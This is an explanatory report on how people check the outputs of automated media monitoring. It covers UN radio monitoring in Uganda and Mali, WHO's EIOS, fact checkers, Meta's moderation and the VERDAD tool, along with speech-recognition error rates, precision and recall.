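# Human review in automated media monitoring: when machine outputs need checking and what it costs

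## What is automated media monitoring, and where do people come into it?

Automated media monitoring uses software to collect broadcasts, news articles or social media posts and pick out those on chosen subjects, such as disease outbreaks, violence, incitement or false claims. Operators use it because there is far more material than their staff could hear or read. *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017) estimates that Uganda's 216 FM stations broadcast about 7.5 million spoken words a day, around 80 times the content of the daily national newspapers. The software makes many errors, so most operators have people listen to or read what it selects before anyone acts on it.

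Suppose a caller to a phone-in show on a small station mentions that people in the next settlement have cholera. A receiver picks up the broadcast, a computer records it, and software cuts out the music. A speech recogniser, which is software that turns speech into text, transcribes the rest, and a filter searches the text for words such as "cholera" or "outbreak". The clip matches, so it joins a queue as a flagged item, meaning a clip, article or post that the software has selected for attention. A reviewer, the person who checks flagged items, plays a short extract of the original audio. If the caller did say that, and the word did not come from an advert or a song, the reviewer translates the passage, tags it by subject and passes it on. Somebody else then asks the district health office whether anyone in the settlement has cholera, and an official decides whether to send a team.

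Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis report a real case similar to this example. A United Nations radio monitoring system in Uganda picked up talk of cholera in northern refugee settlements two days before the government announced an outbreak there in August 2016. Written sources need no receiver or speech recogniser, but the later steps are much the same.

### Who monitors, and what happens to a flagged item

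Aid agencies mostly want to know what people near a crisis are saying, and a flagged item may lead them to change a programme or answer a rumour. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data and innovation unit, describes an example in *Radio mining helps Uganda fight COVID misinformation*. During the pandemic, it searched local radio for rumours and questions about the disease and gave the results to the health ministry, whose partners replied with accurate information.

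Many health authorities look for outbreaks using Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform led by the World Health Organization (WHO) that sorts hundreds of thousands of articles a day, according to WHO's *Collaboration* page. At the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), specialist scientists search for new reports each weekday, mainly through EIOS. They log the relevant ones in a database and escalate the worrying ones within the agency and to government, as UKHSA's *Epidemic intelligence activities* describes.

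Security bodies monitor media for threats. UN Global Pulse's *Radio mining* describes a tool that monitored public radio in Mali for MINUSMA, the UN peacekeeping force, to identify dangers facing its staff and gauge local feeling. Intelligence services presumably do similar work, but they publish very little about how they handle flagged items, so peacekeeping is better documented.

Watchdogs publish what they find, or press someone to correct it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs about a third of a million sentences through its tools on a typical weekday. Its software ranks claims by how likely they are to repay a fact checker's time; the fact checker then listens to or reads the claim, researches it and writes the article, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). Projects that listen for hate speech have a similar shape. One of them, Radiolytica, transcribes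 and analyses community radio in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where, as ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* notes, manual transcription is slow and labour-intensive. (ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

Unlike all of these, social media companies own the place where the item appeared, so they can remove a post or close an account. Software can do either without waiting for a person. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that by June 2026 AI did half of the content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and that the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year.

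### How to count the errors

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. Count the words it substituted, the words it dropped and the words it inserted, and divide the total by the number of words the speaker actually said:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

If a caller says "there is cholera in the camp" and the transcript reads "there is colour in camp", the recogniser has made one substitution and one deletion in six words, a word error rate of 33%. Only the substitution matters to a health authority. Because the rate weights every word equally, two recognisers with the same rate can miss very different numbers of cholera reports.

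Keyword spotting means searching audio for chosen words, and it does not strictly need a transcript. *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages* (2021) compares two approaches. In the established one, a speech recogniser produces a lattice, which is a record of plausible alternative word sequences, and the system searches the lattice for the keyword. In the other, a model detects keywords directly from the sound, which is attractive for languages that lack enough transcribed speech to train a recogniser.

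A classifier assigns an item to a category, usually with a score. Full Fact trained one on 10,000 labelled articles to sort news into 17 topics. WHO and Germany's Robert Koch Institute are developing another for EIOS. It learns from examples that analysts have marked and gives each article a relevance score, so that users can filter out less relevant articles. When a classifier gives scores, someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags an item.

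An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. Out of 1,000 clips, 20 actually concern an outbreak, and the software flags 80.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 64 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Not flagged | 4 (misses) | 916 | 920 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all collected items that are relevant, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A false alarm is a flagged item that is not relevant, and a miss is a relevant item that the software did not flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 16 of 80, or 20%. Recall is the share of relevant items that the software flagged, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Accuracy is a poor guide when relevant items are this rare, because software that flagged nothing would classify 980 of the 1,000 items correctly but miss all 20 relevant ones.

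Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the operator raises it and the software flags only 30 clips, 12 of them relevant. Precision doubles to 40%, and reviewers have 50 fewer clips to hear. But recall falls to 60%, and eight outbreak clips go unheard instead of four.

Operators with reviewers tend to prefer the lower threshold, because reviewers can discard false alarms but cannot recover clips they never receive. *Fast ASR-free and almost zero-resource keyword spotting using DTW and CNNs* (2018) gives this reason for accepting a high rate of false alarms in a radio system for humanitarian monitoring. The reasoning holds only while there are enough analysts to discard the false alarms.

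### Five jobs that go by the name of human review

An operator who promises that a person is involved could mean any of five jobs: choosing what to look for, checking flagged items, verifying that a reported event happened, sampling what the software did not flag, and deciding what to do. Different people often do these jobs, and a system can have plenty of staff for one and none for another.

People decide what to look for before any clip reaches the queue. In the radio systems described in *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages*, the humanitarian agency sets the keywords and refines them over time. Keywords can be hard to choose. Luganda, one of Uganda's main languages, has no specific word for malaria, so a search for malaria has to use the word for fever. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis name the choice of keywords as a possible source of bias in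 the whole analysis. Reviewers would struggle to notice this bias because they hear only the clips that matched. At a social media company, the equivalent job is writing the rules on what users may post.

Most people think of human review as checking flagged items. The reviewer compares the software's output with the original and decides whether the item belongs in the queue. It may not belong because the recogniser detected a keyword that nobody said, or because the keyword was used in a different sense, as when a filter for natural disasters catches a "flood of accusations". *Multilingual acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages* (2024) makes the same point about hate speech: a search for "blood" will return both a call to spill blood and a report on people donating it.

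The distinction affects how long human review will be needed. Stellenbosch University's *Using machine learning to support humanitarian development and relief efforts*, an account by the university whose engineers built the Ugandan speech recognisers, calls the human stage essential because the transcripts contain so many errors. Better transcription could reduce that need, but even a perfect transcript would still contain irrelevant matches such as "a flood of accusations". Removing those takes a reader, human or machine, who understands the sentence.

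Verification means finding out whether a reported event took place. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* gives the definitions that Médecins Sans Frontières used in Ethiopia, adapted from WHO's. A signal is reported but unverified information, including rumours, that may point to a health risk, and an event is a signal that has been verified. If media reports suggest a possible international emergency that a government has not reported, WHO must ask that government for verification. The government then has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and share what it knows, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023). Few signals are verified. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) lists about 604,000 raw signals scanned and two new events verified in one August week.

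People say "confirmed" for both checking and verifying, but the two rest on different evidence. Checking uses the recording, which shows what the caller said. Verifying that there is cholera in the settlement takes a call to a clinic and eventually a laboratory test. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis warn that claims made on the radio are not necessarily true, for example where the speaker has a political motive or likes sensational stories. Reviewers can therefore judge every clip correctly while the operator still reaches a false conclusion. If all 16 relevant clips in the table repeat a single unfounded rumour, precision is still 20% even though there is no outbreak. UKHSA guards against this by seeking official sources where it can and by giving each report a confidence rating based on its source.

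How much the two jobs differ depends on what the operator is looking for. For someone monitoring incitement, the broadcast is itself the event. Once a reviewer has established that a presenter called for killings, and was not quoting someone else to condemn it, little is left to verify. A team that counters misinformation is looking for false rumours, so it would count as a success the same cholera call that a health authority closes as unfounded. Precision and recall are therefore meaningful only once the operator has defined what counts as relevant.

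Fact checkers strictly separate finding claims from judging whether they are true. Full Fact's software looks for claims worth checking, but the charity's position in February 2025 was that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because the answer depends on knowledge of the world and no model can give it reliably. Newer models can look up evidence, so this division may have changed since, but a transcript alone still cannot show whether a claim is true.

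Checking a sample of what the software did not flag is the easiest job for operators to skip, because nothing in the daily queue prompts anyone to do it. The four misses in the table are known only because the example assumes that somebody listened to all 1,000 clips. In real systems, somebody has to listen to unflagged audio to find the misses. To measure how well its software detected a charity's campaign song, the Ugandan team had an analyst listen to the broadcasts. The analyst counted 34 plays, of which the software had caught 23, with no false alarms. A reviewer who checked only the flagged items would have found no errors and would not have known about the other 11 plays. Talk about cholera is harder to detect than a song, because a song is the same at every play and talk varies.

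An operator who samples the unflagged items also won't find material that was never collected. Weak reception may explain some of the missed songs. UKHSA scans about 50 sources outside EIOS to widen its coverage.

The last step is deciding what to do. This requires separate judgement even when the facts are clear, because a verified event may need no response. WHO's *Alert and response* page places an initial risk assessment between verification and any warning. UKHSA asks, among other things, whether an incident is unusual, whether more people are ill or dying than expected, and whether it could cross borders. In the Ugandan system, UN programme managers made the decision. Stellenbosch University's *Low resource radio browsing for agile developmental and humanitarian monitoring in Uganda* reports that they received the analysts' output "for verification and action".

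At Meta, software increasingly checks content and decides what to do with it in one step. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still write the rules, train and evaluate the AI systems, and make what the company calls high-impact decisions, such as the final ruling when a user appeals against a disabled account. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts they should leave alone. It also reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people did and found 10% more violations. These statements can both be true, because average performance can improve while performance gets worse on rare and difficult cases like those the employees described.

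## How is the work divided between software and analysts?

The developers of two radio monitoring systems have described them in enough detail to trace a broadcast from receiver to reviewer. UN Global Pulse and Stellenbosch University began building one in Uganda around 2015, for languages with almost no speech technology. A Detroit journalist launched the other, VERDAD, in 2024 to find misinformation on Spanish-language radio in the United States. Only the Uganda project's team has published how many flagged items its analysts reviewed and how many of those were relevant.

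### The Ugandan system, step by step

UN Global Pulse's Kampala office put receivers in Kampala, which had 59 radio stations, and in Gulu, the largest town in the north, which had 15. The receivers used cheap Raspberry Pi computers (single-board machines about the size of a bank card) with radio dongles and an FM antenna. One antenna served several stations, so staff could not always place it where every station came in clearly. Software then deleted music and other non-speech sound from the hundreds of hours recorded each day.

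One recogniser transcribed Luganda, the main language around Kampala, and another transcribed Acholi, the main language around Gulu. According to Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, they got about 50% of words right in Luganda and 60% in Acholi. Transcripts this inaccurate are hard to read, but the designers needed them only for searching. People who discuss a flood for several minutes use many related words, so a search could find the discussion even if the recogniser got only a few of those words right.

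For each topic, the team wrote three lists of keywords. The software flagged a passage if it contained any word on the required list, which for healthcare included *omusawo* (doctor) and *eddagala* (medicine). Words on the optional list, such as *obulamu* (health or life), were too general to trigger a match but counted as extra evidence. The software rejected any passage that contained a term on the third list, which for healthcare included *okulya obulamu* (literally "eating life"), a Luganda phrase for enjoying oneself. Refining these lists took a lot of time, because people can express the same opinion in many ways.

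Each day the software produced a list of matches, ranked by how many keywords each contained. Analysts then worked in two stages. In the first, they played an extract of the original audio and tagged it as a false match if nobody had said the keywords, not relevant if somebody had said them in the wrong context, or relevant otherwise. They translated relevant clips into English word for word, because a summary might have introduced their own interpretation.

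In the second stage, the analysts assigned each relevant passage to a category, such as "health.disease-outbreak.cholera", and recorded whether the speaker was a member of the public, a newsreader or an official. They started with some categories and added others based on what they heard. The results went into a searchable database.

### What 80,166 matches contained

By September 2017 the analysts had reviewed 80,166 matches and found that about 96% were not relevant. The keywords came from an advert in more than 18,000 matches, or 23% of the total. The pilot studies are based on the 873 relevant matches that the team fully transcribed, translated and categorised.

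These figures imply about 3,200 relevant matches, or a precision of 4%. Analysts checked about 25 matches for each relevant one they found, and about 92 for each one they fully transcribed. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis call the team "relatively small" but do not give its size or the hours it worked.

They also don't divide the 96% into misheard words and words used in the wrong context, although the analysts' tags distinguished the two. The adverts give a minimum for the second group. The keyword really was spoken in those 18,000 clips, so even a perfect transcript would have produced nearly a quarter of the irrelevant matches. Software could probably have filtered out many of these, since an advert is the same at every play and the lab had already trained software to recognise a campaign song.

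### Why the designers accepted so many false alarms

The analysts' job was to discard false alarms, as *Feature exploration for almost zero-resource ASR-free keyword spotting* (2018) also notes. The system took no action by itself, so each false alarm used some of the analysts' time but did no other harm.

Building a better recogniser instead would have required more transcribed speech. *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages* describes collecting transcribed speech as slow and expensive, and reports that it had proved difficult or impossible for many local languages. It was easier to find analysts who understood spoken Luganda than to obtain hundreds of hours of transcribed Luganda.

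The researchers were prepared to accept even more false alarms in exchange for speed. A recogniser for a new language takes a long time to build, so they tried keyword spotting without a transcript, training the software on recordings of 40 chosen words. *Fast ASR-free and almost zero-resource keyword spotting using DTW and CNNs* gives results from about 3,000 short stretches of South African English news:

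| Keyword | Times present | Correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 156 | 93 | 1,149 |
| HIV | 21 | 14 | 1,032 |
| Wounded | 15 | 8 | 1,452 |

An analyst would have to play about 180 clips to hear "wounded" once, and the software would still miss nearly half of the word's occurrences. These figures come from a laboratory test, not the live system. The researchers chose the thresholds for the analysis and expected each operator to set their own. Still, the table shows the trade-off an agency would make if it used this method to start quickly in a new language. It would avoid transcribing speech beforehand, but its analysts would have to reject far more clips every day.

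### Which pilots worked

The system picked up the cholera rumours two days before the government announced the outbreak, during a pilot about refugees. Between July 2016 and February 2017, the team studied what Ugandans thought of the South Sudanese refugees arriving in the country. The filters searched for talk about refugees, and the analysts tagged whatever concerns came up. The rumours therefore seem to have surfaced because people were discussing the settlements, not because anyone was searching for cholera. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis say automatic classification could not have handled the variety of subjects, which ranged from car accidents to livelihoods.

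The two-day lead is weaker evidence for early warning than it may seem. It comes from one outbreak and is measured against the official announcement, and the health ministry may have known earlier. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis present the rumours as a finding of the study, not as a warning that somebody received in time and used.

A second pilot looked for small natural disasters that official records tend to miss. It produced some very specific reports, including one of hail that destroyed 13 buildings and about 100 acres of crops in two sub-counties. The pilot found a great deal of material in the north but much less in the central region. Only 36% of the central reports included a location, and 18% included how much people had lost. A reviewer cannot supply details that the speaker left out, so a relevant clip could still be of little use to a relief office.

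The pilot on health services also found many usable discussions, mostly complaints about poor facilities and difficulty getting medicine. One caller accused government doctors of taking medicine to their private clinics. Analysts sorted these discussions into four categories by hand, partly to limit errors.

The malaria pilot's results were mostly inconclusive. Malaria caused more than 27% of deaths in Uganda, yet the filters found few discussions of it from October 2016 to February 2017. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis suggest that people may not talk about some subjects much on the radio, or that those subjects may be harder to filter. Both explanations seem plausible here, since a disease that common may not be news and the Luganda filter had to search for the word for fever. Analysts could have settled the question only by listening to broadcasts the filters had not flagged.

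### Ranking programmes before processing them

By 2018 the lab had moved some of the human judgement to the start of the process. Hidalgo-Sanchis (2018), in *Experimenting with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence to Support Peace and Security*, describes how staff went through the programmes of 92 stations, about a third of those then operating, and sorted them into four lists:

- Gold: grassroots discussions with callers.
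- Silver: studio discussions with community members or officials, also with callers.
- Bronze: news reports.
- Black: sport, celebrity gossip and music.

The system then ignored everything on the bronze and black lists, so a person could reject a sports programme once instead of rejecting the system's matches from it every day. But excluding the bronze list also removed the news, which the recognisers transcribed best because newsreaders speak clearly. This suits a team that wants to know what ordinary people think, but a health authority looking for the first report of an outbreak might want the news included.

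The lab added other software around the same time. About half of a station's day was music, and a filter dropped any clip that was more than 70% music. A program called Goldie directed computing power to the highest-ranked programmes and gave analysts a screen for tagging and translating clips. Another program, Spock, detected chosen keywords without a recogniser for the whole language. This let the lab start work in a new language much faster, but Spock was less accurate because it could not use the surrounding words to check a match.

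QataLog ("query, assign, tag, analyse") brought radio and Facebook material into one tool. Users chose the keywords and dates, divided the results among colleagues and tagged them. The tool produced rough translations of social media posts, but the radio clips still needed a human translator. Literal meanings continued to cause false matches. The Acholi term for a refugee, *luring ayela*, means "runners of problems", so a search for refugees also returned discussions about athletes. The Lugbara term for HIV/AIDS means "slimming disease", so searches for it returned conversations about slimming. Hidalgo-Sanchis's solution was for analysts to identify these matches by hand.

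Hidalgo-Sanchis also estimates how much labour QataLog saved. With the tool, an analyst could follow more than ten radio stations in real time instead of one. On Facebook, an analyst could tag 500 messages a day instead of 50. The developers made both estimates themselves and do not explain how. The radio comparison is also uneven, because an analyst without the tool hears everything on one station, while an analyst using it hears only the clips that the software has picked from more than ten.

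### What became of the radio system

Stellenbosch University said the system was in continuous use in Uganda and would soon start in Mali, and *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages* still described it as active in 2021. During the pandemic, the Kampala office used it to find COVID rumours for the health ministry. The last published descriptions of it as a working service in Uganda seem to date from about then.

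Mali required new speech recognisers for Bambara, which about 14 million people use, and Maasina Fulfulde, which has about a million speakers. Neither language had speech or text collections ready to train them on. *Multilingual training set selection for ASR in under-resourced Malian languages* (van der Westhuizen, Padhi and Niesler, 2021) reports that first-language speakers transcribed 370 five-minute recordings by hand, which yielded about ten hours of speech in each language. This work is easy to overlook when comparing analysts with and without software, because it is done before the software flags anything.

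The UN peacekeeping force in Mali, MINUSMA, then used the tool. According to UN Global Pulse, staff at headquarters in New York could follow Malian radio almost in real time, which was safer than sending people out to listen. Its account does not include the number of clips, false alarms or threats found.

In 2021 WHO and UN Global Pulse took up the idea for health. They announced a plan to monitor more than 100 African radio stations for questions and false claims about COVID-19, with a dashboard for health officials and fact checkers, according to *New social listening radio tool to aid in COVID-19 infodemic response*, from the UN information centre UNRIC. Some of the project's off-the-shelf speech recognisers did not have "COVID" in their vocabulary or transcribed it as "clover" or "covet", so staff had to find ways to search around the errors. Staff also had to train their own classifier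 to tell favourable from unfavourable talk about WHO, because the one supplied with their tool was not good enough. UN Global Pulse nevertheless found that the radio material reflected real concerns, such as the rise of the omicron variant.

WHO has since worked on adding radio to EIOS, the platform that health authorities already use for news articles. A UN transcription service called Unite Wave turns FM and online broadcasts into text, and software searches the text for possible signals. By January 2025 the first feeds, from South Sudan and Tanzania, were nearly ready, according to an EIOS newsletter. EIOS users would then see radio as text alongside their other sources. They would need a link to the audio to play the clip, as analysts in Kampala always did.

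### VERDAD

Before VERDAD, people had to listen to Spanish-language radio in the United States to monitor it. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *VERDAD is tackling the blind spot in the fight against radio disinformation*, by the tool's founder, Martina Guzmán, describes how a researcher, Stephanie Rodriguez, spent nine months listening in 2023. She recorded false claims by holding a phone up to the computer or wrote them down as fast as possible. For the 2024 election, a Florida campaign group recruited volunteers to listen in rotation and translate, according to Reynolds Journalism Institute's *VERDAD, a new free-to-use tool that helps journalists investigate mis/disinformation*.

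Guzmán, a journalist based at Wayne State University's law school, launched the tool in November 2024 with the design studio Public Data Works. It records the stations' online streams, so it needs no antennas. Willison (2024) interviewed Rajiv Sinclair, one of the engineers, and describes the next steps in *Project*. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap language model from Google, transcribes the audio. A more powerful model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the transcript and picks out possible misinformation. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, then finds exactly when each phrase occurs in the selected audio, and further prompts produce an English translation and a summary. Sinclair first tried using Flash for both transcription and detection, but the results were often confused.

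*Monitoring Spanish Language Misinformation in U.S. using AI*, an undated account from a firm that helped build VERDAD, describes a different arrangement, in which Flash first selects passages using simple rules that favour recall. Software cuts out each flagged passage with some of the surrounding speech, and Pro analyses the clip in depth. The engineers may have changed the design between the two accounts.

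Either way, detection depends on a prompt of several thousand words that Sinclair refined over months, with help from other language models. For each subject, the prompt describes the false claims to look for, gives examples in Spanish and Arabic, and lists legitimate discussions that the model should not flag. For instance, the model should flag claims that climate change is a hoax, but not debate about the cost of environmental policy. The list of legitimate discussions serves the same purpose as the Ugandan exclusion list, but it excludes kinds of argument instead of phrases.

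The prompt also needs maintenance. One flagged clip, from a Florida station on 6 November 2024, was titled "False Claim of Trump Victory", although Trump had just won the election. Sinclair had to add the result to the prompt so that the model would stop flagging true statements about who had won. A topic filter for cholera does not go out of date in this way, because it looks for any talk about cholera, true or false.

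Reviewers using the Verdad app see each flagged clip with its Spanish transcript, English translation, suggested categories and the model's explanation for flagging it. They can play the audio from the right moment, change the categories, add comments and vote the clip up or down, after which it may be removed or re-evaluated, according to National Press Foundation's *The Verdad App Helps Journalists Identify Misinformation, Conspiracy Theories* (2025).

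At launch, VERDAD covered 48 stations and processed about 1,000 hours of audio a day. Later descriptions are less precise. Joy (2025) refers to "dozens of radio stations" in *Spanish-Language Radio Has a Disinformation Problem*, and the Reynolds Journalism Institute reported stations in more than a dozen states in *VERDAD earns $350,000 MacArthur Grant to boost fight against disinformation* (January 2026). The only models VERDAD's builders have documented using are the Gemini 1.5 models and Whisper, which date from 2024 or earlier, so the project may well have replaced them.

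VERDAD's builders have not published its running costs. The nearest figures are two grants, $130,000 for one year in 2024 and $350,000 for three years in 2025, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Wayne State University, Law School*. Spread over 1,000 hours of audio a day, the second grant comes to about 32 cents per hour of audio. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the grant also pays for new features and languages, and VERDAD has had other support. The estimate also excludes most of the cost of reviewing, since the reviewers are mainly journalists and researchers employed elsewhere.

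There is also no published accuracy figure to compare with Uganda's 4%. *VERDAD-ero*, a report by the Miami radio station WLRN, found that random searches often brought up several examples of questionable or false content. That suggests the tool finds real material, but it doesn't show the share of false alarms. Joy reports that Guzmán was still working on the tool's accuracy and precision in December 2025. The new grant will fund better detection, among other things, according to Wayne State University Law School's *MacArthur Foundation awards $350,000 to Damon J. Keith Center*.

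### Which human tasks disappeared, and which remained

| Task | Uganda, 2017 | VERDAD, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the recogniser | People transcribed hours of local radio | Builders used existing models |
| Describing what to find | People wrote keyword lists | People wrote and updated a long prompt |
| Picking out clips | Software matched keywords | Language model judged the meaning |
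| Translating | Analysts | Language model |
| Assigning categories | Analysts | Language model, with corrections by users |
| Listening to the clip | Analysts, before it entered the database | Users, if they chose to, after it appeared |
| Finding out what is true | UN programme managers | Journalists |

Language models took over translation and the first attempt at categories. People also no longer had to spend months transcribing speech, largely because the language was Spanish, which already had good speech recognisers. A team starting today in Maasina Fulfulde might still need to pay people to transcribe radio.

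Machine translation allowed people who don't speak Spanish to work as reviewers, but they can't catch a mistranslation by playing the clip. In Uganda, the person who checked the clip understood its language.

Verifying a claim still takes at least 24 hours and sometimes days, according to Desirée Yépez, a managing producer at Radio Bilingüe who uses VERDAD to find story leads. Caplin News' *Watchdogs sound alarm over disinformation on Spanish-language radio ahead of midterms* describes a Miami broadcast, flagged by VERDAD in February 2026, about a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote. The presenter described the bill correctly but invented a quotation from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. To report on the broadcast usefully, journalists had to separate the accurate part from the false part and ask the station for its side, though it declined to comment.

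The biggest change is when people check the clips. In Uganda, an analyst listened to every clip before it entered the database. VERDAD shows its users clips that the model has flagged and invites them to do the checking. More than 320 journalists and academics had registered by December 2025, according to WDET's *VERDAD disinformation monitoring AI tool receives grant to expand services*, but there is no published count of how many clips they have reviewed. The lack of an earlier check matters little to a journalist who plays a clip and investigates it before writing. But a researcher who counts flagged clips to see which false claims are spreading may be counting mostly clips that nobody has heard.

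## What do speech recognisers get wrong?

Most speech recognisers use both the sound and the word patterns in their training data. When the sound is unclear, they rely more on the word patterns, so a mistake often reads like an ordinary sentence.

A recogniser can cause a false alarm by adding a keyword that wasn't spoken, or a miss by dropping one that was. Reviewers who play every flagged clip, as the analysts in Kampala did, can catch the added keywords. VERDAD's users may read only the transcript, so they may catch only the errors that are noticeable in the text.

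Here is an invented example. A caller to a phone-in says two sentences, and then the station plays a jingle.

| Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|
| People say there is no cholera in the camp. | People say there is now cholera in the camp. |
| The clinic tested my son and it was malaria. | The clinic tested my son and it was malaria. |
| (four seconds of music) | Please do not drink the water. |

The caller spoke 18 words. The recogniser substituted one and inserted six, a word error rate of 39%, yet nothing in the transcript looks wrong. A reviewer who only reads it finds a report of an outbreak followed by a safety warning, and would probably escalate it. Playing the clip reveals the word "no", followed by a jingle instead of a warning. Without the invented warning, the word error rate would be under 6%, an excellent score, but the transcript would still reverse what the caller said.

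Other errors are obvious to a reader. If the transcript read "there is collar in the camp", most readers would guess that the caller meant "cholera". But a filter searching for "cholera" would not select that clip, so no reviewer would see the transcript.

### Missing and misspelt words

Older recognisers can produce only the words on a fixed list. If a speaker uses a word that is not on the list, the recogniser substitutes listed words that sound similar. In UN Global Pulse's radio monitoring, for example, "COVID" could become "clover". The words most likely to be missing are slang and the names of new diseases, villages and politicians, which are often what an operator wants to find. Staff can also search for the substituted words, but a search for "clover" may return farming programmes too.

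Many newer recognisers spell words out in letters or short pieces, so they can produce words that were not in their training data. Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025 for more than 1,600 languages, uses letters. The paper *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version with no training in German transcribed "Was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas komt als nekstes". A German speaker can read that easily, but a filter searching for "kommt" would miss it.

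Native speakers found similar errors when they checked transcripts in 19 African languages for *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026). In Acholi, for instance, "kacato" became "ka cato". Readers could often work out the intended words. Software can also search for near matches, though a looser search will produce more false alarms.

Word error rate exaggerates these small slips because it counts a whole word as wrong when one letter is wrong. Researchers therefore also report a character error rate, which applies the same calculation to letters. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, found a word error rate of 79% in Yoruba but a character error rate of 31%. Tones were among the hardest features to recognise, which matters in Yoruba because pitch can be the only difference between two words.

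Numbers and names cause a different problem, because a wrong one usually looks as plausible as the right one. A reader cannot tell from the text that "fifteen dead" should be "fifty dead". Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, tested recognisers on African languages. Their company's product, Sahara-v2, had a word error rate of 16% on general speech, 20% on sentences containing numbers and 23% on sentences containing names. The largest Omnilingual model they tested showed no such rise. However, they counted errors across the whole sentence, so a recogniser could score well and still get the number or name wrong.

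### Accents, mixed languages and phone lines

Recognisers make more errors on accents that were rare in their training data. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) cites an audit of speakers born in 171 countries, in which error rates were highest for those from sub-Saharan Africa. According to Awobade and colleagues, recognisers with error rates below 5% on standard English tests do five to ten times worse on African accents. A monitoring system could therefore miss more speech from some communities than from others. Nothing in the review queue would show this, so reviewers might conclude that those communities had little to report.

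A recogniser can also write in the wrong language. Olufemi and colleagues trained a small version of Whisper on Luganda, a language Whisper does not officially support. For 124 of 638 test recordings, the model produced long stretches of English instead. Any Luganda speaker would notice this at once, but a search for Luganda keywords would not find those recordings.

Omnilingual lets the operator specify the language in advance. In one of Keren and colleagues' tests, doing so cut the character error rate from 11.8% to 7.9%, largely by preventing output in the wrong language or script. This should help with a station that broadcasts only in Luganda, but probably less with a caller who switches between Luganda and English in one sentence.

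Phone-in programmes are also hard to transcribe because telephone lines remove some of the high frequencies that distinguish consonants such as "f" and "s". *Automatic Speech Recognition for Humanitarian Applications in Somali* (Menon, Biswas and colleagues, 2018) describes a recogniser built for the UN from 1.57 hours of transcribed phone-in radio, which had a word error rate of 54%. *Improved low-resource Somali speech recognition by semi-supervised acoustic and language model training* (Biswas, Menon and colleagues, 2019) reports reducing this to 50% by also training on speech that the recogniser had transcribed itself. These results don't show how much of the error came from the phone line, since a recogniser with so little training would struggle with any audio. The test recordings also totalled only ten minutes.

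Background noise may matter less than whether the recogniser was trained on similar recordings. Keren and colleagues sorted their test recordings by noise and found that, excluding the noisiest 1%, Omnilingual's most accurate model had an average character error rate of about 10% or less, even on the next noisiest 4%. They also trained a smaller model without one of their collections of recordings. Its character error rate on that collection was 21%, compared with 12% for a model trained on every collection, even though other collections covered the same languages.

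### From clean speech to Kenyan radio

*Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages* (Jacobs, Rakotonirina and colleagues, 2023) measured how much worse keyword spotting performs on real broadcasts than on clean recordings. The researchers started with a model that had learned general features of speech from half a million hours of untranscribed audio in 128 languages, including Swahili but not Wolof. They then trained separate recognisers for Swahili and Wolof, using 30 hours, one hour or five minutes of transcribed speech.

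The researchers compared these recognisers with a method that matches words by sound and needs no transcript. It converts each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, so that recordings of the same word get similar lists. *Multilingual acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages* gives the example of "ball" and "pool", which get similar lists because they sound alike, while "water" and "ocean" do not. The researchers trained the method on five unrelated languages: Abkhazian, Czech, Basque, Swedish and Tamil. To search for Swahili keywords, they gave it ten spoken examples of each, which came to roughly a minute of audio for all the keywords together.

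The clean test used recordings of people reading aloud. The researchers had transcripts of these, so they could measure both precision and recall. For the radio test, they took broadcasts from three Kenyan stations, automatically removed as much music as they could, and cut the rest into 19,716 clips. Each system supplied 100 clips that supposedly contained an inflammatory keyword, and a native Swahili speaker checked them by ear.

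| System | Clean Swahili: precision / recall | Clean Wolof: precision / recall | Kenyan radio: precision | Radio clips containing music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, 30 hours | 97.6% / 98.6% | 93.1% / 87.1% | 52% | 30% |
| Recogniser, 1 hour | 96.4% / 76.1% | 93.1% / 74.3% | 42% | 29% |
| Recogniser, 5 minutes | 95.4% / 42.6% | 88.0% / 45.6% | 36% | 17% |
| Matching by sound | 57.1% / 56.1% | 44.0% / 58.4% | 45% | 2% |

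On clean speech, recognisers with less training lost far more recall than precision. The Swahili recogniser trained on five minutes of speech had a word error rate of 62%. When it reported a keyword, the speaker had nearly always said it, but it missed more than half of the keywords, so a reviewer who checked only the clips it flagged would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

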